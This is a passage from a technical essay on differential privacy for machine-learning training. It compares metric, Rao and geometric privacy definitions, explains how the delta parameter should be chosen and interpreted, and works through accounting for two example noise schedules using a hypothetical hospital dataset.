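Margaryan and Gupta apply it to simple classifiers that take embeddings as input. An embedding is a list of numbers with which a pretrained network represents a text or an image. They add Gaussian noise once, to the finished parameters, and not at every step. Abadi and colleagues had rejected that approach for neural networks, but in convex models with regularisation there is a usable limit on how far one example shifts the result. Replacing one of n records with another at distance r changes the average gradient by at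 most L × r/n. The regularisation term pulls the parameters back with strength lambda, so the best parameters move by at most

L × r/(lambda × n)

The noise can therefore shrink in proportion to the radius. Margaryan and Gupta tested this on seven datasets with epsilon = 2 and delta = 10^-6. For the smallest radius, they used the median distance between records with the same label. The comparison model had enough noise to cover any replacement:

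| Dataset | Accuracy with the median radius | Accuracy with full protection |
|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 (bank customers' questions) | 63.6% | 27.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 73.7% | 66.5% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 62.1% | 56.3% |
| AG News (news topics) | 86.2% | 85.6% |

The gain is largest where full protection had removed most of the accuracy, and it is close to zero on AG News, where noise had lowered accuracy only slightly.

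Margaryan and Gupta also use the Gaussian trade-off curve to limit how often reconstruction can succeed. The attacker's chance of guessing the right candidate without the model replaces the false positive rate, and mu is the largest shift within the ball divided by the noise. At their settings mu is about 0.45, so an attacker choosing among ten equally likely candidates succeeds at most 20 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by guessing. This limit is the same for the small radius and for full protection, but with the small radius it applies only if the candidates all lie within r of some reference record. If they are spread over five times that distance, mu is five times larger and the limit rises to about 83 percent.

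Using less noise for the same epsilon weakens protection for people whose plausible alternative records are far apart. If an attacker is wondering whether Jane Smith has a common condition or a very rare one, the two possible records may be much too far apart to fit within the ball.

### Who chooses the distance

The choice of distance determines which facts the guarantee protects. Margaryan and Gupta set the distance between records with different labels to infinity, so their guarantee covers changes to an embedding but not changes to a label. In a model that predicts heart disease, the label is the diagnosis, so the most sensitive fact about Jane Smith would have no protection. Margaryan and Gupta acknowledge this limit and note that protecting labels would require a finite distance between classes.

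To protect a diagnosis strongly, a hospital has to set a short distance between sick and healthy patients, however different they look to a doctor. The diagnosis has a large effect on the gradient, so a short distance makes L large, and the noise has to grow with L. Using distances reduces the noise only for differences that barely affect training or that somebody has decided not to protect.

Xie and colleagues report that most work adopts a ready-made distance, such as straight-line distance or the angle between embeddings, without a principled way of choosing one for the data and the task. They suggest that experts could weight groups of medical features by risk, or that a program could learn the distance. However, a distance learned from patient data carries information about those patients. Margaryan and Gupta require the distance, the radius and any bounds used to set the noise to be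 public or to come from a separate private calculation.

Guarantees that use different distances are also hard to combine. Suppose the hospital publishes two models trained on the same patients, one with epsilon₁ under distance d₁ and the other with epsilon₂ under d₂. If d₂ is never more than c times d₁, the pair satisfies epsilon₁ + c × epsilon₂ under d₁. But a few unusual pairs of records can make c very large, and if no finite c exists, the rule gives no combined guarantee.

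Attacks on text show that a distance can leave out information an attacker uses. Some tools satisfy metric privacy for each word by randomly replacing it with a word of similar meaning. Xie and colleagues cite attacks that recovered 70 to 94 percent of the original tokens from two such tools. The noise on each word was independent, but the surrounding words still gave a language model strong clues about the original word. A distance between whole passages would describe this risk better, but would probably require far more noise.

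### Distance between output distributions

Another line of work measures the distance between the two output distributions and leaves the records alone. In *Rao Differential Privacy*, Soto (2025) objects that the Kullback–Leibler and Rényi divergences are not true distances, because they can be asymmetric and can violate the triangle inequality. He proposes using the distance that C. R. Rao introduced in 1945. A mechanism satisfies Rao differential privacy with budget theta if the Rao distance between its outputs on neighbouring datasets is at most theta.

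The Rao distance is the length of the shortest path between two distributions within a given family, such as all normal distributions. Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data can reveal a small change in a parameter, sets the length of each small step. For normal distributions with a fixed standard deviation s, the Fisher information about the mean is 1/s² everywhere. Moving the mean by a small amount dm therefore adds dm/s to the path, and the whole distance is

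|m − m′| / s

For a Gaussian release, the largest value of this ratio is mu, so ordinary Gaussian noise has the same privacy parameter under Rao privacy as under Gaussian differential privacy.

The composition rule is also the same. Two releases with budgets theta₁ and theta₂ have a total budget of √(theta₁² + theta₂²), but Soto proves this only for independent releases, whose joint density is a product. In training, each step depends on the parameters that earlier steps produced. The composition theorem for Gaussian differential privacy covers this case, but Soto's proof does not.

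Soto's proof that processing an output cannot weaken the guarantee has another gap. It replaces the distance within a family by a distance through the space of all distributions:

2 × arccos( ∫ √(p(y) × p′(y)) dy )

For normal distributions with mu = 1 this gives 0.98, which is close to 1, but it never exceeds pi, however large mu becomes. The paper thus proves composition for one distance and protection under post-processing for another. The gap looks repairable, since processing can never increase Fisher information, but a corrected theorem would have to specify which family the processed outputs belong to.

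A more serious weakness is that theta does not limit the probability of rare events in the way that mu does. Soto counts the absence of a delta as a strength, on the grounds that the definition leaves no room for the outright leaks that delta permits. A simple program shows otherwise. It prints "yes" with probability 0.23 if Jane Smith's record is in the data and with probability one in a billion if it is not. For a yes-or-no output with probabilities p and p′, the Rao distance is

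2 × |arcsin(√p) − arcsin(√p′)|

which here comes to 1.0. Schedule A has the same Rao distance under addition or removal. Yet the program gives its reader near-certain knowledge of her membership in almost a quarter of runs, and schedule A almost never does. Gaussian differential privacy separates the two clearly, with a mu of 1 for schedule A and about 5.3 for the program. Soto suspects that Rao privacy and Gaussian differential privacy measure the same thing, but the example shows that they agree only for particular kinds of noise.

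The same problem affects the claim that Rao privacy composes more tightly than pure differential privacy. For 100 releases with Laplace noise and an epsilon of 0.1 each, the Rao total is 1 and the pure total is 10. A Rao total of 1 does not guarantee that probabilities change by at most a factor of e. In very unlikely runs, the factor can still reach e^10, or about 22,000.

Soto derives the distance for Laplace noise, Gaussian noise and a family that includes both. Random batches produce mixtures, which none of these cases cover. For noisy training, Rao privacy currently gives a second way to derive mu for full-batch schedules. For other schedules, mu has better theorems than Rao privacy does.

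### Privacy on curved spaces

*Geometric Rényi Differential Privacy* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has the title closest to "geometric differential privacy", but it uses the ordinary Rényi bound as its privacy measure. It adapts the noise to outputs that lie in a curved space, such as wind directions, which are points on a circle or sphere, and the covariance matrices from some medical scans, which must stay positive definite. Ordinary Gaussian noise can push such an output outside the permitted space, and forcing it back distorts it.

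Their method starts a random walk at the true answer, lets it wander within the space for a time t, and publishes the point it reaches. The privacy depends on how quickly the walk forgets where it began, which depends on curvature. If the Ricci curvature, an average measure of how a space bends, is nowhere below −K, and one person can move the true answer by at most Delta, then

divergence(alpha) ≤ K × alpha × Delta² / (2 × (1 − e^(−2Kt)))

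In flat space, K tends to zero and the bound becomes alpha × Delta²/(4t). The walk then produces Gaussian noise with variance 2t in each coordinate, so this is the same exact value as for any Gaussian release. The three kinds of space differ more as the walk gets longer. With alpha = 2 and Delta = 1, the bound gives:

| Duration of the walk, t | Unit sphere (K = −1) | Flat space (K = 0) | Hyperbolic plane (K = 1) |
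|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.1 | 1.00005 |

On a sphere, a long walk is almost equally likely to end anywhere, so the output reveals next to nothing about where it started. In a negatively curved space such as the hyperbolic plane, paths spread apart so fast that a walk's long-run direction still depends on its starting point. Chang and colleagues prove that this dependence never vanishes, so a longer walk cannot bring the divergence down to zero. They therefore pull the walk towards a fixed public point. If the pull is stronger than K, the influence of the starting point eventually fades and any level of privacy is possible, but the answers are also drawn towards the public point.

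*Gaussian Differential Privacy on Riemannian Manifolds* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) had earlier extended mu to spaces with bounded Ricci curvature. Both methods could matter for models with geometrically constrained parameters, such as rotations. But the parameters of an ordinary neural network form a flat space, and DP-SGD adds its noise in that space. In this flat case, K = 0 and the geometric bound gives the Rényi divergence that any accountant already computes for a full-batch step.

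### Noise and clipping that follow the gradients

Several training methods with geometric names keep the usual definition of privacy and try to get a more accurate model from the same epsilon and delta. In *Analyzing and Optimizing Perturbation of DP-SGD Geometrically*, Duan, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe that a gradient's direction matters more to training than its length. In their example, a gradient has length 2 and points at an angle of 60 degrees, and one draw of noise turns it to about 55 degrees. Halving the clipping norm halves both the gradient and the noise, so the angle stays at about 55 degrees. Tuning the clipping norm or the learning rate can therefore correct errors in length but not errors in direction.

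GeoDP, a method by Duan and colleagues, adds noise to a gradient's direction and length separately. In their tests, it preserved directions better than DP-SGD but numerical values worse. They describe its privacy guarantee as the same as DP-SGD's, but this holds only if the noise on the direction covers the largest change in direction that one example can cause. If an engineer assumes a smaller change to add less noise, any neighbouring datasets that exceed it fall outside the stated guarantee, and a comparison at equal epsilon is no longer fair.

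*GeoClip* (2025) changes the coordinates in which DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise. Gradients often vary much more in some directions than in others, and their coordinates tend to be correlated. GeoClip estimates this pattern from the noisy gradients released in earlier steps, which uses no extra privacy budget, and aligns its coordinates with it. One example can still move the clipped sum by at most the clipping norm in the new coordinates, so the standard privacy accountants apply without change. *Equivariant Differential Privacy* instead fits the noise to symmetries built into the model, such as the rotational symmetry of a network that treats rotated copies of an image alike. It reports higher accuracy than ordinary noise gives at the same privacy budget. Engineers can state either method's privacy guarantee as an epsilon and a delta, a rho or a mu.

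## How small delta must be, and under which definitions

A careless choice of delta can make an (epsilon, delta) guarantee worthless. Canonne (2021), in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?*, shows why with an algorithm that publishes a random fraction delta of a database's records in full. The arithmetic is simpler if the algorithm instead publishes each record independently with probability delta.

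Such a program satisfies (0, delta)-DP. Suppose a hospital runs it with and without Jane Smith's record. Unless the program selects her record, which happens with probability delta, the output has the same distribution in both cases, so the probability of any event differs by at most delta. Epsilon is zero, its best possible value, but the program gives no protection to the patients whose records it selects.

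With n records, the program publishes n × delta of them on average, and it publishes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − delta)^n. Gomez and colleagues list the deltas that De and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. At those deltas, and at VaultGemma's, the record-publishing program would do the following:

| Training data | Records | Delta | Records published on average | Chance of publishing at least one |
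|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10^-5 | 0.5 | 39% |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 8 × 10^-7 | 1.0 | 64% |
| VaultGemma | about 12.7 billion sequences | 1.1 × 10^-10 | 1.4 | 75% |

The engineers trained all these models with Gaussian noise, which carries no comparable risk, but a reader cannot rule out the risk from epsilon and delta alone.

The chance of at least one disclosure is never more than n × delta. To keep it to at most one in a thousand for 50,000 records, delta has to be at most 2 × 10^-8. This is why the rule is to keep delta far below 1/n. NIST (2023) notes in its draft guidelines that once delta exceeds 1/n, the definition permits a mechanism that always releases the data of one randomly chosen person. The final guidelines by Near and colleagues replaced this draft in 2025.

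Delta limits the risk to each person separately, so the rule limits the average number of disclosures but not how many can happen at once. A program that publishes the whole database with probability delta, and otherwise publishes nothing, also satisfies (0, delta)-DP. For 50,000 records and delta = 10^-5, the average is again 0.5 disclosures per run, but this program exposes all 50,000 people in one run out of 100,000 and nobody in the rest.

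### Why Gaussian noise fails gradually

Like Mironov, Canonne stresses that the privacy guarantee weakens gradually with Gaussian noise, unlike with the record-publishing program. In the Gaussian release with mu = 0.5, epsilon is about 2 at delta = 10^-5. The privacy loss exceeds 2 in about 9 out of 100,000 outputs and 4 in about 5 out of 10^15. With the same delta, the record-publishing program has an infinite loss once in 100,000 runs.

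A loss of 4 multiplies the attacker's odds by about 55 but still leaves some doubt. An attacker who was 10 percent sure that the hospital used Jane Smith's record becomes 86 percent sure. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) calls this a "graceful failure" because the attacker's certainty can approach 100 percent but never reach it.

Gaussian noise has thinner tails than Laplace noise, but only Laplace noise caps the privacy loss. *The magic of Gaussian noise* calculates that about 849 of a million Laplace draws fall more than five standard deviations from zero, while a million Gaussian draws will probably all fall within that range. Far from the centre, the ratio between two shifted Laplace curves stays constant, whereas the ratio between two shifted Gaussian curves keeps growing because the curves fall so steeply.

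### Delta is not the probability of failure

*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes delta as the probability that the privacy guarantee may be broken. An expert interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) described it more carefully as how much of a person's data could be exposed in the worst case. In *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026), Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi consider interpretations like the survey's misleading, because the probability of a loss above epsilon can be several times delta.

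A definition with the popular meaning does exist. A mechanism satisfies probabilistic differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets,

probability that loss > epsilon ≤ delta

This condition is stricter than (epsilon, delta)-privacy, but researchers rarely use it because processing an output can break it. Suppose a program has three possible outputs, and someone then merges two of them:

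| Output | Probability with Jane Smith's record | Probability without it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Leak" | 1% | 0% | infinite |
| "High" | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| "Low" | 49% | 75% | 0.65 |
| "Leak" and "high" merged | 51% | 25% | 2.04 |

With epsilon = ln 2, the allowed ratio is 2. Before the merger, the loss exceeds epsilon only for "leak", so the program satisfies the probabilistic definition with delta = 0.01. After the merger, the loss exceeds epsilon in 51 percent of runs, although the merged output contains less information.

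The standard definition handles this case correctly because its delta measures the size of the excess. Before the merger, the smallest valid delta is 1%, the full probability of "leak". After the merger, it is still 51% − 2 × 25% = 1%. Delta has a less intuitive meaning under this definition so that the guarantee still holds after the output is processed.

Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, show how much the popular reading can overstate a guarantee. In their example, employees say whether their manager supports them, and the manager sees noisy totals that satisfy the standard definition with epsilon = 0.1 and delta = 10^-7. The manager starts out 50 percent sure that a certain employee answered no. Under pure privacy with the same epsilon, the manager's belief would always stay between 48 and 52 percent. Under the popular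 reading, it would leave that range at most once in ten million releases. Kazan and colleagues prove only that it stays in the range with at least 99 percent probability.

Delta gives a much better limit on losses well above epsilon. Saeidian and colleagues state it for any whole number k of at least 2:

probability that loss > k × epsilon ≤ delta / (1 − e^(−(k − 1) × epsilon))

In the example, the manager becomes more than 55 percent sure of the employee's true answer with probability at most about one in a million. But when the tail is thin, the bound can be far above the true probability. For the Gaussian release with epsilon = 2 and delta = 10^-5, the bound on the probability of a privacy loss above 4 is about 1.2 in 100,000, while the true probability is about 5 in 10^15.

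### The price of a smaller delta

For fixed Gaussian noise, reducing delta raises epsilon roughly in proportion to √ln(1/delta), as the standard conversion from rho implies. The increase is slow. Schedule A, with 100 full-batch steps and sigma = 10, has these exact values if the hospital has 50,000 records:

| Choice of delta | Delta | Records a record-publishing program would expose on average | Epsilon for schedule A |
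|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 2 × 10^-5 | 1 | 4.21 |
| Fixed at 10^-5 | 10^-5 | 0.5 | 4.38 |
| 1/n^1.5 | 8.9 × 10^-8 | 0.0045 | 5.37 |
| 1/n² | 4 × 10^-10 | 0.00002 | 6.33 |
| Cryptographically small, for example | 10^-20 | 5 × 10^-16 | 9.51 |

Lowering delta from 1/n to 1/n² makes it 50,000 times smaller and raises epsilon by half. The hospital is only reporting a different point on the same privacy profile, so the noise, the model and its accuracy stay the same.

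If the record-publishing program publishes each record with probability 10^-5, it cannot get a delta below 10^-5 by accepting a larger epsilon. A reader can therefore learn something from a second (epsilon, delta) pair. If the hospital can quote a finite epsilon at a delta of 10^-20, the probability of total failure is at most 10^-20 for any one patient.

### Why different deltas spoil a ranking

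A lower epsilon looks more private, but the comparison is meaningful only at the same delta. Gomez and colleagues compare a Gaussian mechanism reported as (8, 10^-9) with one reported as (6, 10^-5). Converting both to mu gives 1.26 for the first and 1.31 for the second, so the mechanism with the higher epsilon is more private at every point of the trade-off curve. The order also comes out correctly when both use the same delta:

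| Reported pair | mu | Epsilon at delta = 10^-5 | Epsilon at delta = 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 10^-9) | 1.26 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| (6, 10^-5) | 1.31 | 6.0 | 8.3 |

Researchers often set delta according to the size of the dataset, so published epsilons for different datasets often can't be compared. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* that no absolute criterion determines when a delta is negligible, so an organisation can choose one that makes its epsilon look small. In an extreme example from NIST's draft, a guarantee of rho = 0.1 converts to epsilon = 1.45 at delta = 10^-2 and to 4.39 at delta = 10^-20. NIST advises comparing converted guarantees only at equal deltas and publishing the original parameters so that others can repeat the conversion.

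A very small delta can also make a guarantee look weaker than it is. The US Census Bureau reported epsilon = 19.61 at delta = 10^-10 for its 2020 redistricting data. Taken alone, that pair would allow an attacker to identify almost every member at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Terada and colleagues calculate that the zCDP guarantee the Bureau originally proved is as strong at this false positive rate as pure privacy with epsilon = 4.25, which limits the attacker to about 70 percent of members, though that is still a weak limit.

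An equal delta may not be enough to compare different kinds of noise. Terada and colleagues show that a single (epsilon, delta) pair can rank Laplace and Gaussian noise of equal variance in the wrong order of privacy. For example, suppose one person can change a count by 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.41. Laplace noise then satisfies pure privacy with epsilon = 1, while Gaussian noise has epsilon = 2.94 at delta = 10^-5. Laplace noise is safer at a false positive rate of 1 percent, where an attacker can identify at most 2.7 percent of members, compared with 5.3 percent under Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise is safer at a false positive rate of 20 percent, where the limit is 45 percent, compared with 54 percent under Laplace noise. Because the trade-off curves cross, neither mechanism is more private overall.

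### What a measure without a delta rules out

Pure differential privacy, zCDP, Rényi privacy and Gaussian differential privacy have no delta until they are converted to an (epsilon, delta) guarantee. If the privacy parameter is finite, and the order is above 1 for Rényi privacy, no output can prove that a particular person's record was used.

A Rényi bound at a single order gives the weakest limit on large but finite losses. When the likelihood ratio rises tenfold, the limit on its probability falls by a factor of only 10 at order 2, compared with a billion at order 10.

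Pure privacy requires a lot of noise when one person affects many numbers. Ted considers 50 counts of visits to medical specialists, where one patient could change every count. Pure privacy with epsilon = 1 needs Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 71 on each count, while Gaussian noise with epsilon = 1 and delta = 10^-5 needs only 26. A gradient has far more than 50 coordinates, and one example can change all of them.

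In its draft, NIST advised against building mechanisms on (epsilon, delta)-privacy when another measure would work, because the other measures give the same or better accuracy without the risk of total failure. This is good advice for ordinary DP-SGD, and following it has no drawback there. But Canonne goes too far in suggesting that total failure cannot really happen with the algorithms people use, since some useful algorithms depend on a small chance of it.

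One example is a table that counts patients by diagnosis and lists only the diagnoses found in the data, as the database command GROUP BY does. If Jane Smith is the only patient with a rare disease, its appearance in the table proves that her record is in the data. A hospital can add Laplace noise to each count and drop every diagnosis whose noisy count is below a threshold. With epsilon = 1, a threshold of about 14 keeps the chance of listing her diagnosis to one in a million. If it is listed, the privacy loss is infinite, because it could not have been listed without her record. The table therefore has no finite rho or mu, but it satisfies (1, 10^-6)-DP. To avoid needing a delta, the hospital would have to name every possible diagnosis in advance and publish a noisy count for each.

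Delta can also rise when engineers try to guarantee an accurate result. Lyu and Steinke (2025), in *Differentially Private Algorithms that Never Fail*, describe an algorithm that checks its private answer and replaces it with a non-private one if the error is too large. Suppose a hospital retrained a model without noise whenever the noisy version was too inaccurate. If this happened in up to 1 percent of runs, every patient would lose protection in those runs, and the delta in the proof would have to increase by 0.01.

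Lyu and Steinke also give a safer method, which repeats the private algorithm until a noisy measurement of its error is acceptable. If one record can change the error by at most 1, this roughly quadruples epsilon and multiplies delta by 2/(1 − b), where b is the original chance of an unacceptable result. With b = 0.01, delta about doubles, but the accuracy target has to be slightly looser.

### Delta inside zCDP

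Approximate zCDP, the compromise that Bun and Steinke offer for mechanisms that can fail outright, has a delta of its own. A mechanism satisfies delta-approximate rho-zCDP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets, an analyst can set aside outcomes with a total probability of at most delta on each dataset, and the remaining output distributions satisfy

divergence(alpha) ≤ rho × alpha for every alpha above 1

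The record-publishing program meets this definition with rho = 0 because its output distributions are identical once the analyst excludes the runs that select Jane Smith's record.

Over successive releases the values of rho add up, and the total delta is at most the sum of the separate deltas. To convert the result to an ordinary pair, the analyst picks a second allowance, delta′, for the tail of the remaining loss. The standard conversion from rho gives the epsilon at delta′, and the two allowances combine:

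total delta = delta + (1 − delta) × delta′

A single reported delta combines the probability of outright failure with the allowance for the Gaussian tail, but this conversion keeps them separate. Suppose the one-in-a-billion hardware fault from the schedule B example can also occur at each of the 100 steps of schedule A. The run then satisfies approximate zCDP with rho = 0.5 and delta = 10^-7. At a total delta of 10^-5, the conversion gives epsilon = 5.30, the same to two decimal places as without the fault. But the hospital can no longer use the conversion to justify a total delta below 10^-7, however large an epsilon it accepts.

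### Current conventions

According to Gomez and colleagues, conventions for delta vary, but researchers often use 1/n^c with c above 1, or a cryptographically small value. The choice of c matters because with 50,000 records and c = 1.1, a record-publishing program would still expose 0.34 records on average, which is not far below one. Many theoretical papers require delta to be smaller than the inverse of any polynomial in n. That condition describes how delta shrinks as datasets grow, so it doesn't give a specific value for a hospital with 50,000 patients.

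Lyu and Steinke suggest a delta of at most 10^-6 for a compelling guarantee. In its draft, NIST considers 10^-5 reasonable in most cases when the guarantee comes from rho, mu or a Rényi bound, because total failure is then impossible and delta is less critical.

For Gaussian noise, the 1/n rule for delta is only a reporting convention. Using the same delta for every dataset, and reporting rho, mu or the noise schedule with it, is more useful than adjusting delta to each dataset. For any mechanism that can fail outright, the 1/n rule should apply to the probability of that failure, and the separate delta allowed for the Gaussian tail can be larger.

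### Counting patients or records

In the rule, n must be the number of protected units. Suppose a hospital has 50,000 patients with forty records each, and protects single records with delta = 10^-5. There are two million records, so a program that publishes each record with probability delta would expose 20 of them on average, not the 0.5 obtained by using the number of patients as n. Each patient would have about a 1 in 2,500 chance of having at least one record published. For other mechanisms, the delta for forty records together can be more than forty times the delta for one.

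If the hospital protects everything a patient contributed, the same delta covers all forty records. Then n counts patients instead of records, so 1/n is 2 × 10^-5 rather than 5 × 10^-7. The stronger protection therefore has a more lenient threshold for delta, and a very small delta may only mean that the protected units are small and numerous.

With text, the number of units, n, can depend on how the text is split into sequences. Ponomareva and colleagues note that the same epsilon and delta give substantially different protection to 32-token and 128-token sequences. Splitting the same text into 32-token sequences instead of 128-token ones also quadruples n, so 1/n falls to a quarter of its value.

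*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends protecting whole users, or larger groups, whenever possible, and NIST's draft also treats user-level protection as the best default. However, it is often unclear whose data an example is. An email can be sensitive for its recipient as well as its sender, and a guarantee that assigns each email only to the sender does not account for the recipient. One way to provide user-level protection is to keep at most k records from each person, but one person can then change a result k times as much as a single record could, so the noise has to grow with k.

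Kazan and colleagues report that many deployments protect one user's activity on one day. A person who contributes on 30 days then counts as 30 units, and a program that publishes records would expose at least one of her days with a probability of almost 30 times delta.

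## The measures applied to the same noise schedule

The measures summarise the same pair of output distributions in different ways, so their totals for the same noise schedule can differ greatly.

### Schedule A in full

Each full-batch step of schedule A has mu = 1/10 and rho = 1/200, and the composition rules give

total mu = √(100 × 0.1²) = 1

total rho = 100 × 1/(2 × 10²) = 0.5

The Rao distance is also 1 if the noise level stays fixed along the path between the two distributions. If the noise level may change along the path, the distance depends on whether the run is described as many steps or as one equivalent step. It is 0.9998 for the 100 steps of schedule A but 0.98 for a single step with sigma = 1, although an attacker learns exactly the same from both. Mu and rho are the same for both descriptions.

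An epsilon needs a delta and a method of calculation. The oldest method starts from the textbook formula for one Gaussian release,

epsilon per step = √(2 × ln(1.25/delta per step)) / sigma

For a total delta of 10^-5, each of the 100 steps may have a delta of 10^-7, for which the textbook formula gives an epsilon of 0.572 per step. Basic composition adds these epsilons, for a total of 57.2. The earlier comparison of composition rules used the same sum but with the exact epsilon of each step, which gave a total of 44.7.

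The other methods combine the steps before converting to epsilon:

| Method | Formula | Epsilon at delta = 10^-5 | Epsilon at delta = 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding textbook guarantees | 100 × √(2 × ln(125/delta)) / 10 | 57.2 | 71.5 |
| Standard conversion from rho | rho + 2 × √(rho × ln(1/delta)) | 5.30 | 6.94 |
| Tighter Rényi conversion | rho × alpha + ln(1 − 1/alpha) + (ln(1/delta) − ln(alpha))/(alpha − 1), at the best alpha | 4.73 | 6.47 |
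| Exact privacy profile | delta = Φ(mu/2 − epsilon/mu) − e^epsilon × Φ(−mu/2 − epsilon/mu) | 4.38 | 6.17 |

The tighter conversion works best at an order of about 5.4 for the first delta and 7.1 for the second. The exact value, epsilon = 4.38, can easily be checked by hand, since the two terms of the profile there are 0.0000522 and 0.0000423, which differ by about 0.00001.

All eight epsilons are for the same training run. A hospital that switched from the first method to the last could report that epsilon fell from 57 to 4.4 without protecting any patient better. The standard conversion overstates epsilon by 21 percent at the larger delta and by 12 percent at the smaller one, so a fixed correction factor would not work for both.

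When a report gives only one summary, the regret measures how far the reported curve falls below the exact one. Mu has zero regret here. The exact pair (4.38, 10^-5) has a regret of about 30 percent, close to the 31 percent for a report with no privacy guarantee. For rho = 0.5, the regret is at most about 5 percent. A reader who also knows that the run used only full-batch Gaussian noise can recover the exact curve from rho, because mu is then √(2 × rho).

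### Moving noise from one step to another

Nothing in these calculations requires every step to have the same noise. For full-batch training with a noise multiplier of sigma_t at step t,

mu² = 2 × rho = sum over all steps of 1/sigma_t²

The privacy guarantee depends only on this sum. Fifty steps with sigma = 20 contribute 0.125 and fifty with sigma = 7.56 contribute 0.875, so together they match schedule A. The whole trade-off curve is the same, regardless of the order of the steps.

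The effect on the model differs, since later updates can amplify or correct the noise from earlier ones. Biccari and Song (2026), in *When to spend privacy*, ask how to divide a fixed rho between steps so that the final parameters are as close as possible to those of a run without noise. They first prove a version of the sum rule for DP-SGD that ignores the privacy gained from random batches. They then show that an optimal schedule by this criterion always uses the whole budget, because any unused part could reduce the noise in the last step.

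In a simplified model of training, where each step acts on the accumulated error as a fixed linear map, the best division has a short formula. Let a_t be the weight with which noise added at step t reaches the final squared error. Then

share of rho for step t = √a_t / (sum of √a_s over all steps s)

The uneven schedule above gives each later step seven times as much of the budget as each earlier step. That would be the best choice if noise in the later steps had 49 times the weight, and it would reduce the expected squared error by 36 percent compared with schedule A. If the later steps had only four times the weight, the best uneven schedule would reduce the error by 10 percent. The rule does not inherently favor early or late steps. Changes in the learning rate, for example, can change which steps should have low noise.

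In Biccari and Song's experiments, the optimised schedules kept the parameters closer to those of the noiseless run than several simpler rules did. This closeness is only a proxy for accuracy, and improving predictions was harder. They report better predictions than with equal noise in a setting where the learning rate restarts during training, but a simple rule based on the learning rate did about as well there.

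The hospital must also choose the schedule without using its patients' data, or count the privacy loss from using it. If a private procedure with a budget of rho₁ picks the schedule and training then uses rho₂, the combined guarantee is rho₁ + rho₂.

### Why random batches break the sum rule

With random batches and a small sampling rate q, the evidence from one step grows, as in the limit formula for mu, with

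q² × (e^(1/sigma²) − 1)

and no longer with 1/sigma². The two expressions behave alike when sigma is large, because e^x − 1 is close to x for small x. When sigma is small, the exponential grows much faster, so a few steps with little noise can cost more than many noisy steps save.

Suppose two runs each have 10,000 steps with q = 0.01. The first uses sigma = 1 throughout, and the second uses sigma = 2 for 5,000 steps and sigma = 0.756 for the other 5,000. These are the noise levels of the earlier example divided by ten, and the sum of 1/sigma² is again the same for both runs. With full batches, the two runs would give identical guarantees. With random batches, the total Rényi divergence of order 2 is 1.72 for the even schedule and 2.52 for the uneven one. If Jane Smith's record enters a batch with little noise, the output of that step reveals a lot about it, and extra noise in other steps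 cannot undo that.

The sum rule is still a good approximation at the noise levels that De and colleagues used, provided that the sampling rate stays fixed. They trained one CIFAR-10 model from scratch for 906 steps at sigma = 40, and fine-tuned another for 250 steps at sigma = 21.1 with the same batch size. The sums of 1/sigma² are 0.566 and 0.562, and both models have a published epsilon of 1.

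Under random sampling, an engineer can test each candidate noise schedule with a numerical accountant before training. *StraightDP* (2026) does this for image generators. It divides training into phases, each with its own clipping norm and noise multiplier, and rejects any plan that exceeds the budget under an exact accountant. Varying these settings between phases changed the results no more than changing the random seed did. Varying the noise is a legitimate way to use a privacy budget, but the gains published so far are modest.

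### The totals for schedule B

The published guarantee for schedule B is epsilon = 8 at delta = 10^-5. As with schedule A, other methods give other values:

| Method for schedule B | Epsilon at delta = 10^-5 |
|---|---|
| Smallest valid rho (11.3), standard conversion | 34.1 |
| Rényi divergence at order 4, standard conversion | 8.75 |
| Rényi divergence at order 4, tighter conversion | 8.00 |
| Gaussian curve with mu = 1.57 | 7.45 |

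The published 8 appears to come from the calculation in the third row. At order 4, the exact formula for random batches gives a total divergence of 4.91, which the tighter conversion turns into 8.00. The value of 7.45 is a tighter bound for the same noise. The first row is so high because the rho calculation doesn't count the privacy gained from random batches. Rao privacy has no published total for schedule B.

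Gomez and colleagues compared four summaries of schedule B with its exact trade-off curve:

| What the report contains | Regret |
|---|---|
| One (epsilon, delta) pair | 21.7% |
| rho | 21.8% |
| The Rényi divergences at many orders | 20.8% |
| mu | 0.1% |

An attacker who starts out undecided about Jane Smith's membership will be wrong at least 22 percent of the time under schedule B. A report with no privacy guarantee would put this minimum at zero, for a regret of about 22 percent, the highest possible. The regrets for the pair and rho are close to that, so by this measure they give the reader almost no more information than an empty report would.

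The same loss appears at a single point on the curve. If the attacker accepts a false positive rate of 10 percent, the exact bound on the true positive rate is 61 percent, but the bound from the pair alone is 99.95 percent. Kulynych mentions an informal convention that an epsilon below 10 is acceptable in machine learning. This pair meets the convention, yet on its own it still allows an almost perfect attack. The convention works only because people who use it assume that the mechanism behaves like Gaussian noise, which the pair does not guarantee.

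The comparison understates the accuracy of the Rényi divergences. Gomez and colleagues calculated the regret by converting the divergence at each order into (epsilon, delta) pairs with a closed formula, because the best available bounds were slow and numerically unstable. Those bounds, given in the paper's appendix, produce a much better result. The mean privacy loss, which is the Rényi limit at order 1, is about 1.23 for schedule B. That value alone guarantees that an undecided attacker is wrong at least 15 percent of the time, and it lowers the regret to about 7 percent. Most of the 20.8 percent regret therefore comes from the conversion. Even so, the list of divergences is longer than mu and far less accurate.

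The same approach cannot make rho useful here. With rho = 11.3, the mean privacy loss could be as high as 11.3, and an attacker who starts with even odds could then be right almost every time. Rho was a good summary of schedule A, but random batches make it nearly uninformative for schedule B, even though mu rises only from 1 to 1.57.

### The mu of 1.3 in a published table

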